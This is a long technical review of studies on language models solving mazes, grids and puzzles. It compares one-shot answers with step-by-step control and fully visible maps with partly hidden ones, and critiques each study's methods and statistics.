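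*Shortest paths without a map* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1991) analyzes the best ratio a search strategy can guarantee between the distance travelled and the length of the shortest route. One of its cases reduces to searching along a line. Suppose the exit lies in a long corridor, at an unknown distance to the left or right. A good method is to go one step left of the start, then two steps right of it, then four left, doubling the distance each time. In the worst case, the exit is just beyond a turning point, and the searcher explores the other side before coming back to it. The total distance is then close to nine times the distance to the exit, and no method can guarantee a better ratio.

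When long walls stand in open space, a searcher without a map cannot guarantee a path within any fixed multiple of the shortest one. Suppose the exit is $n$ units ahead and the searcher meets a thin wall of length $n$, centered in front of it, after every unit of progress. Each wall forces it about $n/2$ sideways, so it travels a distance on the order of $n^2$. Someone with a map could first move sideways, by at most about $n^{3/2}$, to a line that only about $\sqrt{n}$ of the walls cross. That route is on the order of $n^{3/2}$ long, so the ratio of the searcher's distance to this one grows like $\sqrt{n}$. If the obstacles are small squares of equal size, a careful searcher can keep its detour to about 50% over long distances.

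These are worst cases, in which an opponent places the walls to do the most harm. They prove that some gap can be unavoidable, but not how large it is on Medium. Only a comparison with a search algorithm limited to the same 5×5 view could measure it.

Such algorithms have existed for decades. *D\* Lite* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) describes a robot that treats every unknown cell as free, computes the shortest path to the exit and follows it until it sees that a cell on the path is blocked. Then it recomputes the path from where it stands. The paper contributes a way to do this quickly, by updating only the distances that have changed and that matter for the new path. In the small 6×6 maze, this robot would go up first, because it counts the unknown cells there as free, and so would make the same 11-move trip as before.

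On Hard, a standard planner would probably also begin by going straight up, so the models' choice to do so is no sign of poor planning. Sandfuchs and colleagues count this early commitment among the models' coarse heuristics, though they grant that it is reasonable under a 5×5 view. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (1997) shows that the planner's strategy has good guarantees on grids, but that on some kinds of map it isn't the best possible in the worst case.

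Sandfuchs and colleagues left out planners because of their rule against tools, but running a planner separately for comparison would not have broken that rule.

Huang and colleagues ran such a comparison on 100 maps of nine rooms, where the player has to fetch a coin. A program that knew the map needed 4.09 actions on average. A second program, which lacked the map and always walked to the nearest room it had seen but not yet visited, needed 7.15, or 1.75 times as many. A third, which filled in the missing connections by a fixed rule and planned all the way to the coin, needed 13.60. So a program that isn't a language model can have a ratio close to GPT-5's 1.9 merely because it lacks the map. These numbers don't apply directly to Medium, because the robot there can see the exit on its map, while the player in these rooms doesn't know which direction the coin is in. A planner on Medium might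 do considerably better than 1.75.

The models do waste some steps through poor choices. Arghal and colleagues saw even leading models backtrack needlessly in partly hidden grids. The results of Sandfuchs and colleagues give a rough lower limit on this waste. GPT-5-mini needed 60 steps on Easy without examples and 28 with them, although the examples contained nothing about the maze, so almost all of its 34 extra steps were avoidable. On Hard, GPT-OSS-120B took 43 steps and GPT-5 took 32 with the same view, so about 11 of GPT-OSS-120B's 19 extra steps were avoidable. GPT-5 on Medium can be compared only with its own runs with examples, which were four steps shorter. Its other 19 extra steps may come from poor choices or from not having the map.

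## Is it size, path length, branching or unknown mechanisms that defeats the model?

Sandfuchs and colleagues ruled out size as a cause of failure by keeping the grid size fixed, but their layouts still differed in several ways at once. Other studies from 2026 tried to vary size, route length, junctions or rules separately. In many of them, the model had to give the whole route in one answer, which limits what they can show about next-action control.

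### Larger mazes or more difficult ones

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,050 mazes in seven sizes, from 3×3 to 30×30 cells, not counting walls. Each size had three difficulty levels, set by the amount of branching. Exactly one route connects any two cells, so only one branch at each junction is correct. Three instruction-tuned models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, received a list of the open cells and wrote the whole route at once.

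DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% of the 3×3 mazes, 6% of the 10×10 mazes and none of the larger ones. The other two models each solved at most 2% of the 7×7 mazes. Difficulty level made little difference. The three models together solved 30–32% of the 5×5 mazes at every level, and 10–14% of the 7×7 mazes.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that size matters far more than branching. But they always put the start and the goal in opposite corners, so the route passes through at least 5 cells in the smallest mazes and at least 59 in the largest. Routes in larger mazes also pass more junctions. Their "size" therefore combines grid size, route length and the number of choices, and only the density of branches varies independently.

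### Single questions about the same maze

To find out why the models failed, Jiang and colleagues also asked them single questions about the mazes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

| Question | By guessing | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which neighbouring cells are open? | 25 | 32–56, depending on size |
| Is this cell a dead end? | 50 | 50–64, depending on size |
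| Which general direction is right, partway along the route? | 25 | 42–67, depending on size |
| Which branch of this junction leads to the goal? | 25 | 67 at 3×3, about 40 at 20×20 and 30×30 |

The models could still answer some of these questions in mazes that they could no longer solve. Jiang and colleagues infer that the models keep the separate skills but fail to combine them over a long route. The table supports this only in part. The answers about dead ends are barely better than guesses, and a model that often misjudges which neighbouring cells are open can hardly write a faultless route. A test of the reasoning model o3-mini is stronger evidence, though it used few mazes and the model's low reasoning setting. In 20×20 mazes, o3-mini was almost always right about open neighbours and was right about direction 88% of the time, yet it solved no maze of 15×15 or larger.

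The researchers included control questions that involve no navigation. When asked to list the open cells in one row, the models were 92–100% correct at every maze size, which rules out the explanation that they can't read such a long description. The description is also the same for every question about a maze, so its length alone can't explain why a model answers one question and fails another. However, when the models had to count all the open cells, accuracy fell from 97% to 20% as the mazes grew. Part of the problem may therefore be combining many items from a long list, whether or not they describe a space.

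Simple multiplication also explains much of the collapse. If a model picks the right branch with probability $q$ at each of $k$ junctions, and the choices are independent, it gets all of them right with probability

$$q^k$$

At 10×10, the models chose correctly 48% of the time when asked about a single junction, and a route had about 5.5 junctions. The chance of choosing correctly at every junction would then be $0.48^{5.5}$, or about 2%, the success rate that Jiang and colleagues observed.

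They argue that multiplication alone can't explain the failures, because the models chose worse at junctions while writing a route than when asked about one junction. Accuracy was 43% on routes against 52% on single junctions at 7×7, and 12% against 40% at 30×30. This suggests that long routes add some difficulty of their own, but the two measures are not quite comparable. A guess at a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, while a model that has lost its place on the route may get every later junction wrong.

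Jiang and colleagues also looked for the first mistake in each of 1,484 failed routes. About 59% of first mistakes were wrong choices at junctions, 39% were errors in reading the cells, such as stepping into a wall, and 1% were errors in overall direction. The most common reading error was a jump between two cells that don't touch. *GraphWalk* (2026) reports the same error in models from GPT-4o to o4-mini that had the whole maze in their prompt. Errors in direction are probably more common than the 1% figure suggests, because a gradual drift takes many moves to show, and by then the model has usually hit a wall or taken a wrong turn.

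### When an algorithm walks the corridors

One of Jiang and colleagues' tests comes closer to next-action control. A program moved along corridors, backed out of dead ends, and prompted the model for a decision only at junctions, which the prompt identified as junctions. On medium-difficulty mazes, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 2% to 94% at 7×7, from 0% to 80% at 10×10, and from 0% to 70% at 15×15. DeepSeek-V3 improved by 30 to 52 percentage points. By 30×30, success had fallen back to nearly zero, though the two largest sizes had fewer than 50 mazes each.

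A second version of the program prompted the model for decisions in the same way and gave it the same record of its earlier choices. But the prompt did not mention junctions, and the model had to find its own way out of dead ends. With this version, GPT-4o solved only 8%, 4% and 0% of the mazes at the three smaller sizes. At 7×7, both versions called the model about 16 or 17 times per maze, so the difference didn't come from extra attempts.

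The headline collapse in this study is a one-shot result, but these older chat models also did badly with feedback in the second version. The first version is harder to interpret because, in a maze without loops, a searcher that backs out of every dead end and tries another branch will eventually reach the goal, even if it picks branches at random. The program backed out of the dead ends, and the prompt listed those already found. Jiang and colleagues report no baseline with random choices at the junctions, so it's unclear how much of the 94% was due to GPT-4o's judgement.

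### Long routes without junctions

Path length can defeat a model even when it has nothing to decide. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) simplifies Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked cells, to one box in a straight corridor. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction. Three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, had to write down every move in advance. They became unreliable once the solution needed more than about 25–30 moves.

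Monti and colleagues think the models miscounted the cells. Small error rates compound over cells as they do over junctions. With a 2% chance of error per cell, a model would succeed 55% of the time over 30 cells and 13% of the time over 100.

Next-action control should remove most of this problem, because the model can keep pushing until the box reaches the marked cell, without first working out how many moves that takes. GPT-OSS-120B's results in Sandfuchs and colleagues' mazes fit this explanation. It reached the exit in every run, even where it needed about 50 steps.

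Two studies of other kinds of model also suggest that path length is the obstacle, rather than size or branching. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that among language models trained to plan without writing down the intermediate steps, larger models could handle more branches but not much deeper plans. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested models that generate a video of the solution. On grids of the same size, success fell as the route got longer (a correlation of −0.81), while short routes remained solvable on large grids. Neither result transfers directly to a prompted language model that sees the outcome of each move.

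### Switches that nobody explains

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses next-action control in MultiNet v2.0-Gridworld, a set of mazes from 8×8 to 14×14 cells. The model sees each maze from above as an image and can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, toggle something or declare itself done. The prompt names the goal and the actions but does not explain what the objects do.

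Some mazes have a locked door and a key of the same colour. Others have a gate that opens when the agent stands on a switch, which looks like a circle on the floor, and uses the toggle action. Both mechanisms take about the same effort to operate, but a matching key and door are familiar from elsewhere, while nothing in the image connects the circle to the gate.

Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted 50 mazes. Six of the 150 attempts succeeded, four of them by Claude. None of the 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and gate succeeded, although an agent stood on a working switch in 38 of them. The models used the toggle action 132 times in total. It opened a door 15 times, flipped a switch twice and otherwise did nothing.

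Because so few attempts succeeded, Guruprasad and colleagues mainly analysed how far the agents got. They defined progress as

$$p = 1 - \frac{d(s_T)}{d(s_0)}$$

where $d(s)$ is the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from state $s$, $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_T$ the final one. An agent that starts 40 actions away and ends 30 away has made a progress of 0.25. The count includes picking up keys and opening gates, so getting the right key counts as progress.

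They then tested how well different features of a maze predict progress. They used $R^2$, the share of the variation in progress that a fitted straight-line formula accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Feature of the maze | $R^2$, all 150 attempts | $R^2$, 69 attempts at mazes needing at most 45 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest solution | 0.171 | 0.012 |
| Number of gates | 0.122 | 0.255 |
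| Number of switches | 0.104 | 0.247 |

Solution length is the best predictor over the whole set, but on the shorter mazes it predicts almost nothing and the mechanisms matter most. Guruprasad and colleagues explain that a very long route keeps progress close to zero whatever else the maze contains, so the effect of the mechanisms only shows when the goal is within reach. Each formula also took into account which model was playing, so a feature alone explains at most the share given in the table, and even solution length leaves at least 83% of the variation unexplained.

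The result for length also depends on measuring progress as a fraction of the solution's length. Average progress was 0.29 on mazes needing up to 30 actions and 0.07 on mazes needing more than 60, but the number of actions gained was similar. The agents came roughly 6 to 9 actions closer to the goal on the short mazes and 4 to 7 on the long ones. They may have got stuck after about the same number of useful actions regardless of maze length, in which case the longer route had little to do with why they stopped.

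The results for switches are more informative, since the agents often reached the right cell without trying the right action. But they cover only one unfamiliar mechanism, drawn in one way. Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be how the switch was drawn rather than its unfamiliar function.

### Why the image-only test understates ability

Before the main test, Guruprasad and colleagues tried 12 versions of the set-up on 15 other mazes with the same three models, making 45 attempts per version. All but the first version changed one thing about the standard set-up.

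| Set-up | Solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Standard: one action per turn, with an image and a text description | 27 |
| Extended reasoning switched on | 30 |
| Shorter prompt | 27 |
| Explanation of each mechanism added | 25 |
| No worked example | 25 |
| Several steps planned per turn | 20 |
| Whole sequence of actions in one turn | 11 |
| Text summary instead of the three previous images | 17 |
| Previous turns kept as a chat | 15 |
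| Current image only, no history | 14 |
| Compass directions instead of turning left and right | 12 |
| No text description of the current state | 5 |

Choosing one action at a time worked best on these mazes. Success fell to 20 when the models planned several steps per turn, and to 11, less than half the one-action result, when they had to give the whole sequence at once. With only 45 attempts each, the first drop could be chance, but the second is too large for that.

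Removing the text description had the largest effect, reducing solved mazes from 27 to 5. Guruprasad and colleagues still chose this version for the main test because they wanted to know whether a model can work out what its action did by comparing the images before and after it. This is a legitimate question, but the test mixes the ability to see small changes with the ability to navigate. Claude, for example, spent most of its last actions driving into walls, without any text feedback that it had not moved.

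The 6 successes in 150 attempts are therefore a poor estimate of what these models can do in a maze. The 15 trial mazes were not the same as the 50 main ones, so the results don't show how many of the main mazes the models would have solved with a text description.

The trials also give reason to doubt that the models failed mainly because they didn't know what a switch does. Explaining the mechanism in text made no noticeable difference, at least on these mazes.

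### Telling the model the rules

A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that unknown rules can be the main obstacle, at least for a strong model. In the *Witness* puzzles used by Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), the player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths count as solutions. The model reads the board as text and can't run code. It can send up to 16 actions at a time, so this is not quite next-action control.

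Ning and colleagues ran the first five levels of eight games with three prompts. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number needed by people who also had to discover the rules, and 100 means roughly that the model solved every level as efficiently as they did. Without help, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9. General advice on exploring and testing ideas raised this to 63.6, while stating the rules raised it to 97.8. With the rules, Opus 5 solved all five levels in each of its 40 runs.

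Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 8.0 without help and 10.1 with the rules. It evidently had trouble finding a valid path even when given the rules for what made a path valid. The two models therefore fail the same puzzles for different reasons, which may partly explain why studies using different models reach different conclusions about the cause. Ning and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for this test, so the small model might do better with it on.

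### Fully visible mazes in 2026

When the rules are known and the whole maze is visible, some recent reasoning models solve nearly all small and medium-sized mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models images of mazes and asked them to give a shortest path, or say that none exists, in a single answer. The main set has 100 mazes of up to 13×13 cells, counting walls as cells. The largest are therefore only about as big as Jiang and colleagues' 7×7 mazes, which measure 15×15 with their walls and border. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes at its medium reasoning setting but only 15 with reasoning switched off.

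When GPT-5.5 had to answer immediately, without reasoning, a moderate number of walls was enough to make it fail most mazes. It solved all eight mazes that were empty or nearly so, but only 2 of 15 with walls on about a quarter of the cells. With reasoning, it solved 13 of those 15. In another group of 15 mazes, where the grid stayed at 9×9 and wall density ranged from 0 to 45%, reasoning raised its score from 0 to 13.

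Rodríguez Salgado found that the models first turn the image into a grid of text and then try paths one after another. The Claude models do this visibly in their written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, so for GPT-5.5 he relies on indirect evidence, such as how much text it generates and how much better it does when allowed to reason. When he told Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to build a text grid, it built one anyway.

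He concludes that a high score doesn't mean the model plans visually as a person does. This matters less for whether a model can find its way, since a search through text can also find the right route. But that search takes more work as mazes grow. On ten mazes of 20×20 cells, GPT-5.5 got four right. Three of those had no route, so it found a route in only one of the seven mazes that had one.

These seven mazes don't establish a firm limit. Two of the failed answers hit the maximum length of 8,192 tokens (pieces of words). Three others had the right number of steps, but the scoring program rejected their paths. The program stores at most 50 shortest paths for each maze, and a 20×20 maze can have more, so some of the rejected paths may have been correct.

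A model can also plan well but score poorly because it misreads the image. When Rodríguez Salgado replaced the image with a correct text grid, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 of 100 mazes, up from 31. Sonnet 4.6 went from 6 to 80, though it also had more reasoning in the text version.

The way the maze is written out also matters. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared character grids with lists of connected cells, again asking for the whole path at once. When told to think step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid. At 9×9, it solved 42% and 14%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat showed a similar pattern, but GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both formats. Without the step-by-step instruction, Gemini did better with the grid (34%) than with the list (8%).

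Opus 4.7 solved 90% of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes when they were presented as character grids, so at least some language models can read that format. The four models that Li and colleagues compared had such similar scores on character grids, 26–34% at 5×5 and 10–14% at 9×9, that something in the prompt or the scoring may have held them all back. Still, size alone can't explain why success falls as mazes grow in one format if models solve the same mazes twice as often in another.

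The same model can also score very differently depending on what it is asked about a visible maze. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models images of mazes and asked which marked points connect to a target. GPT-5.5 answered 9% of these questions correctly, GPT-5.6-Sol 33% and GPT-6 Astra 71%, while random guessing would give 4%. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set of points. GPT-5.5 scored 96% in the other study, but the gap may also reflect differences in the mazes or in the amount of reasoning, which alone changed its score in that study by 81 points.

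The most recent comparison, *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without feedback on visible mazes, shown both as images and as text. The two models solved 82–99% of the mazes in a single answer, and 96–100% when they gave at most three moves at a time and then saw the updated board. Feedback helped a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, even more, raising its success rate on the text version from 49% to 84%.

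The same two leading models did worse on Sokoban, solving 62–82% of its levels in a single answer and 81–87% with feedback. In a maze, an agent can walk back from a dead end, but in Sokoban a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Feedback after that push comes too late to help, so the model has to plan ahead even if it acts only a few moves at a time.

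## How much harder is it when the model sees only part of the environment?

When the whole maze was visible, the leading models of 2026 rarely failed once they got feedback every few moves. If part of the map is hidden, the best action depends on what that part probably contains. The best action can even be a step that brings the model no closer to the goal but reveals something useful.

### Acting on a belief

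Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the current belief state assigns to state $s$. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum is calculated first and updates the old belief to account for the action, where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$. The factor $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of making observation $o$ in the new state, so multiplying by it gives more weight to states that fit what the player saw. The sign $\propto$ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

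Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in room A or room B. When it looks around, it sees a red light with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B. It looks and sees the light. Looking doesn't move the robot, so the sum leaves both rooms at 0.5, and the new belief in A is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

If it had seen no light, the belief in A would have dropped to 0.11.

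The sum matters once the robot moves. If its next move takes it from A to B half the time and does nothing in B, the belief in A falls from 0.82 to 0.41 before the robot has observed anything new. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, say that an earlier version of their algorithm left out this sum, which gives wrong beliefs whenever an action can change the state.

The same example shows how much a look is worth. Say the exit is to the left in A and to the right in B, and a wrong turn adds ten steps. A robot that guesses loses five steps on average. A robot that looks first and follows the evidence turns the wrong way 15% of the time and loses 1.5 steps on average, so looking is worthwhile if it takes less than 3.5 steps. After seeing the light, a second look would save only about 0.6 of a step. After seeing no light, a second look would save nothing, because B would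 remain the better guess whatever the robot saw. A good player therefore has to know when to stop looking as well as when to start. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that how much language model agents should explore likewise depends on their uncertainty and the resources each action uses.

Real mazes have far too many possible states to write out the belief in full. In the small 6×6 maze from the first example, the robot starts with 11 unknown cells inside the outer wall, which allows $2^{11}$, or 2,048, layouts. Going up reveals two of those cells and leaves 512 layouts. A 19×21 grid has 323 cells inside its border, so it can have vastly more. A map with question marks for the unknown cells holds the same information as the full belief if moves are reliable and the view is correct, as in the mazes of Sandfuchs and colleagues. If the position is also uncertain, or the view can be wrong,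 one map is not enough because the player has to weigh several possibilities.

In theory, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the next choice, so the best action is the same after any two histories that lead to the same belief. But a language model reads the text of the history and may respond differently to two such histories. Chattopadhayay and Halder therefore have a program compute the belief and show the model only the result. They also point out that no known fast algorithm always finds the best behaviour over a limited number of steps, and that no algorithm can always find it when the number of steps is unlimited.

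### Backtracking in the fog

Arghal and colleagues planned to run their grid experiments twice, once with the whole grid visible and once with most of it under fog. In the fogged version, the agent reveals cells up to three steps away unless a wall blocks its line of sight. Revealed cells stay on the map, and the goal appears only once the agent has seen it. The prompt also contains the agent's past positions and actions and the whole conversation so far.

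The main model tested, the small reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, did badly when it could see only part of the environment. It retraced its path needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already uncovered. Setting its reasoning effort to "high" did not help. Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step from its current position and almost never with its earlier moves. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned backtracking either, even at high effort. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, did not run into walls, but it made the other two errors and also focused narrowly on the next step.

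Heading for a known dead end is the clearest of these errors, because the map in the prompt already showed the dead end. But some backtracking is unavoidable when a player explores without a map. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports similar behaviour on an open 5×5 grid where the reward's location was hidden. Models often returned to cells they had already searched unless the prompt gave explicit guidance.

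Arghal and colleagues describe these as initial tests and leave the setting to future work. They give no success rates for the fogged grids, so their observations show what goes wrong but not how often. In the mazes of Sandfuchs and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B always reached the exit, which suggests that such errors need not keep a model from its goal. However, it could see the exit on the map from the start, whereas an agent in the fog first has to find the goal.

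The fully visible grids are much better documented. Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each of 300 grids and measured the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route. That share fell from 97% on 7×7 grids to 79% on 15×15 grids, and from 100% on empty grids to 67% on the densest mazes. The model therefore makes many errors on large or dense grids even when nothing is hidden. Needing a key did not in itself cause failures, since the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs on a small visible grid.

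### A blurred internal map

Arghal and colleagues also examined what GPT-OSS-20B represents internally when given a visible grid. They trained probes, small classifiers that take some of the model's activations and a cell's coordinates and predict what is in that cell. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the layout.

The best probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and 76% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe identified only 39% on those grids, so the information is present but not in a simple form. The decoded maps usually marked the agent and the goal in roughly the right place but spread each over several neighbouring cells, and they showed the walls poorly. Even on 15×15 grids, the most likely position for the agent or the goal was on average less than two cells from the true one.

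On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this blurred, decoded map. This suggests that many errors come from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the model's moves overall matched the real grid more often (about 87%) than the decoded map (about 83%). The probe evidently misses some of the model's information about the maze, so some of the blur may come from the probe.

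The probe could identify 75% of cells before the model's written reasoning and 60% after it. Over the same period, the model's next move became easier to predict from its activations (66%, up from 42%), but sequences of five or more moves became harder to predict. Arghal and colleagues think the model loses some of its information about the overall layout as it chooses the next move.

The researchers probed only the visible grids, so their findings may not explain the tunnel vision in the fog. The model also may not use the map that the probes find. When the researchers altered the activations in a single layer, at the positions they had probed, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

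### Exploring badly or reasoning badly

A model in a partly hidden environment can fail because it doesn't gather the right information or can't put together what it has gathered. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. Its text world has three connected rooms with four objects in each. The model can turn, look, and walk to an object in view, for at most 20 steps. Then it answers questions about the layout, such as where one object lies in relation to another. In other runs, the model instead reads the log of a program that has explored the same rooms. The table gives average scores out of 100.

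| Where the model's information came from | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The true map | about 95 | about 95 |
| Log of a program that explores thoroughly | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Log of a program that explores quickly, in about 9 steps | 83.9 | 86.7 |
| The model's own exploration | 72.0 | 81.5 |

When given the true map, both models answered almost everything correctly, so the questions were not too hard for them. Poor exploration hurt GPT-5.2 far more than Gemini. GPT-5.2 took 11.4 steps on average, more than the quick program, but learned less than the program did. It tended to go through each new door before it had finished exploring the current room, and it often stopped too early with steps left. Gemini usually turned around and scanned each room before moving on.

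To stop at the right time, a model must identify what it has not yet observed, and the models were only moderately good at this. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to pick out the unobserved points, GPT-5.2 scored 64.5 and Gemini 79.2. Missed points and wrongly picked points both lower the score.

The paper states that the more rooms there are, the more a model loses by exploring for itself instead of using the thorough program's log. In the text world, GPT-5.2's loss grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four, but Gemini's shrank from 6.1 points to 3.5. In the version with images, the loss grew for both models. More hidden space therefore makes exploration a bigger problem for some models but not for all. The task is also to answer questions rather than reach a goal, and a model may need much less than a complete map to find an exit.

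### Key fragments, noise and shifting rules

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested next-action control in a much harder environment. The player must collect three key fragments and open a door within about 200 steps. It sees only a 5×5 window around itself, in which up to a fifth of the cells may be wrong or unreadable. Moves sometimes fail, hazards spread, and conditions change every 25 steps. Every 50 steps, the game moves the player to a fixed cell. After 100 steps, the player's actions become less reliable or more expensive.

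The player can use energy to widen its view for one step or to reveal undetermined cells nearby. The game also has "rule tiles", whose effect the prompt doesn't explain. Touching one produces a key fragment half the time if the player has plenty of energy. Otherwise it may produce a hazard or nothing. By default the game places only two fragments on the map, so the player has to get the third from a rule tile or an undetermined cell.

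Each model played 50 games per grid size. The table gives the percentage it won.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that all the leading models get worse as the grid grows. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell steadily. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did better at 10×10 than at 8×8. With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of

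$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has one of about 10. Both of these rises could be chance, and so could GPT-5 mini's small overall decline. GPT-5.2's drop of 22 points is more than twice its standard error and is probably real. Averaged over the four stronger models, success was 45%, 33% and 31.5%, so almost all of the decline came between the two smaller sizes.

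This decline can't be attributed to the limited view. The outer ring of the grid is always wall, so a 6×6 grid has only 16 inner cells. The 5×5 window covers all 16 from the four central cells and nine from a corner. The best model still lost half its games at this size, so most of those losses must have another cause, such as the false readings, the undetermined cells, the unexplained tiles or bad luck with the third fragment. The main results include neither a random player nor one that knows the rules, so it's unclear how many of the games a good player could have won.

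A larger grid hides more from the model, since the window covers at most 25 of the 64 inner cells at 10×10. It also makes games longer. At 6×6, the four stronger models won in 23 to 43 steps on average, so many of their wins came before the first forced move at step 50. At 10×10, GPT-5.2 averaged 85 steps in its wins. The longer games exposed it to more changes in conditions, forced moves and spreading hazards.

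To separate the causes, the researchers switched off all disturbances and then varied one at a time: the noise, the share of undetermined cells, the spread of hazards or the frequency of forced moves. They did not vary the size of the window. Each data point comes from only five games, so the standard error is about 22 percentage points at a success rate of 50%. Some results look paradoxical, such as GPT-5.2 winning almost every game when the game moved it every ten steps, and doing better with moderate noise than with none. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that such disruption can help a model explore, but with so few games, luck is at least as good an explanation.

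All four stronger models spent energy on gathering information early and then mostly moved. GPT-5 mini gathered far more information this way than the others and needed the fewest steps in its wins, but it did not have the highest win rate. Qwen3, which answered without reasoning and won one game in 150, used its energy to touch tiles from the start and hardly ever used any to look.

### Hidden walls and hidden positions

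Potapov's mazes have invisible walls. The player must find a key, use it to open a treasure chest and carry the treasure to the exit. The simplest mazes contain nothing else. Others add rivers, or pits that drop the player into another pit, and both can make the player's position uncertain. The table shows the percentage of successful runs under the larger of two step limits, for a random walk and four light models. The first row averages two sets of mazes.

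| Maze | Random walk | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 21 | 8 | 57 | 75 | 28 |
| 3×3 with rivers | 22 | 2 | 53 | 51 | 8 |
| 3×3 with pits | 25 | 23 | 36 | 42 | 34 |
| 4×4 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 39 | 17 |
| 4×3 with rivers and pits | 21 | 10 | 25 | 27 | 9 |
| 5×4 with rivers and pits | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The 3×3 mazes nearly isolate the effect of a hidden position, because the walls are hidden in all of them and the random walk does about equally well with or without rivers and pits. Gemini's success rate fell from 75% to 51% with rivers and to 42% with pits. GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse with rivers and much worse with pits. MiniMax did worse with rivers but slightly better with pits, so the effect is not uniform, and each row uses different mazes. Still, losing track of their position probably hurt the two best light models.

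None of the light models beat the random walk on the 5×4 mazes, but these also have both rivers and pits, so size is not the only possible cause. The effect of size is clearer in the plain mazes, where GPT-5 Mini fell from 57% at 3×3 to 8% at 4×4, no better than chance, although its step limit rose from 70 to 160. Gemini still did four times as well as the random walk at 4×4.

Stronger models did better on the 5×4 mazes. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in about 40% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 30%. These figures are rough, because Potapov did only a few runs and does not say how many. He considers both rates far below what people achieve, but gives no human success rates for these mazes.

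He takes the failures as evidence that language models don't build a reliable internal map from a log of moves. This is plausible, and it fits with the finding that stronger models improve when they write notes. But the framework also contains practice mazes with an open map, and he reports no results for them, so the reader can't tell how much of the failure comes from the hidden map and how much from the rules about keys, chests, rivers and pits.

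These results don't show the limit of what a model can do in a partly hidden world with more help. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra visited 139 of the 256 rooms and collected 33 of the 100 gems in *MazeBench*, a three-dimensional world with unexplained mechanisms. The median among the 50 best human players was about 137 rooms and 29 gems. But the model could write and run programs to record the rules it had discovered and search for routes, so this was not prompt-only control.

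### A test that hides only the map

A clean test would have the same model solve the same mazes twice, choosing one action at a time, with the same start, goal, moves, step limit and prompt format. In one version the map would show every cell. In the other it would show only the cells seen so far, and these would stay on the map so that forgetting them could not cause any difference in results. A search algorithm with the same restricted view would serve as a baseline.

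It is hard to change how much of the environment a player sees without changing something else. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) compares a 5×5 view, a 7×7 view and the full grid while keeping the actions, rewards and step limits the same. But its small views show the world relative to the player, and its full view uses fixed directions, so the format changes along with the amount of information. The players are also programs, not prompted models. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, the visible reward always stays in one place, while the hidden one moves to a new random cell in each episode.

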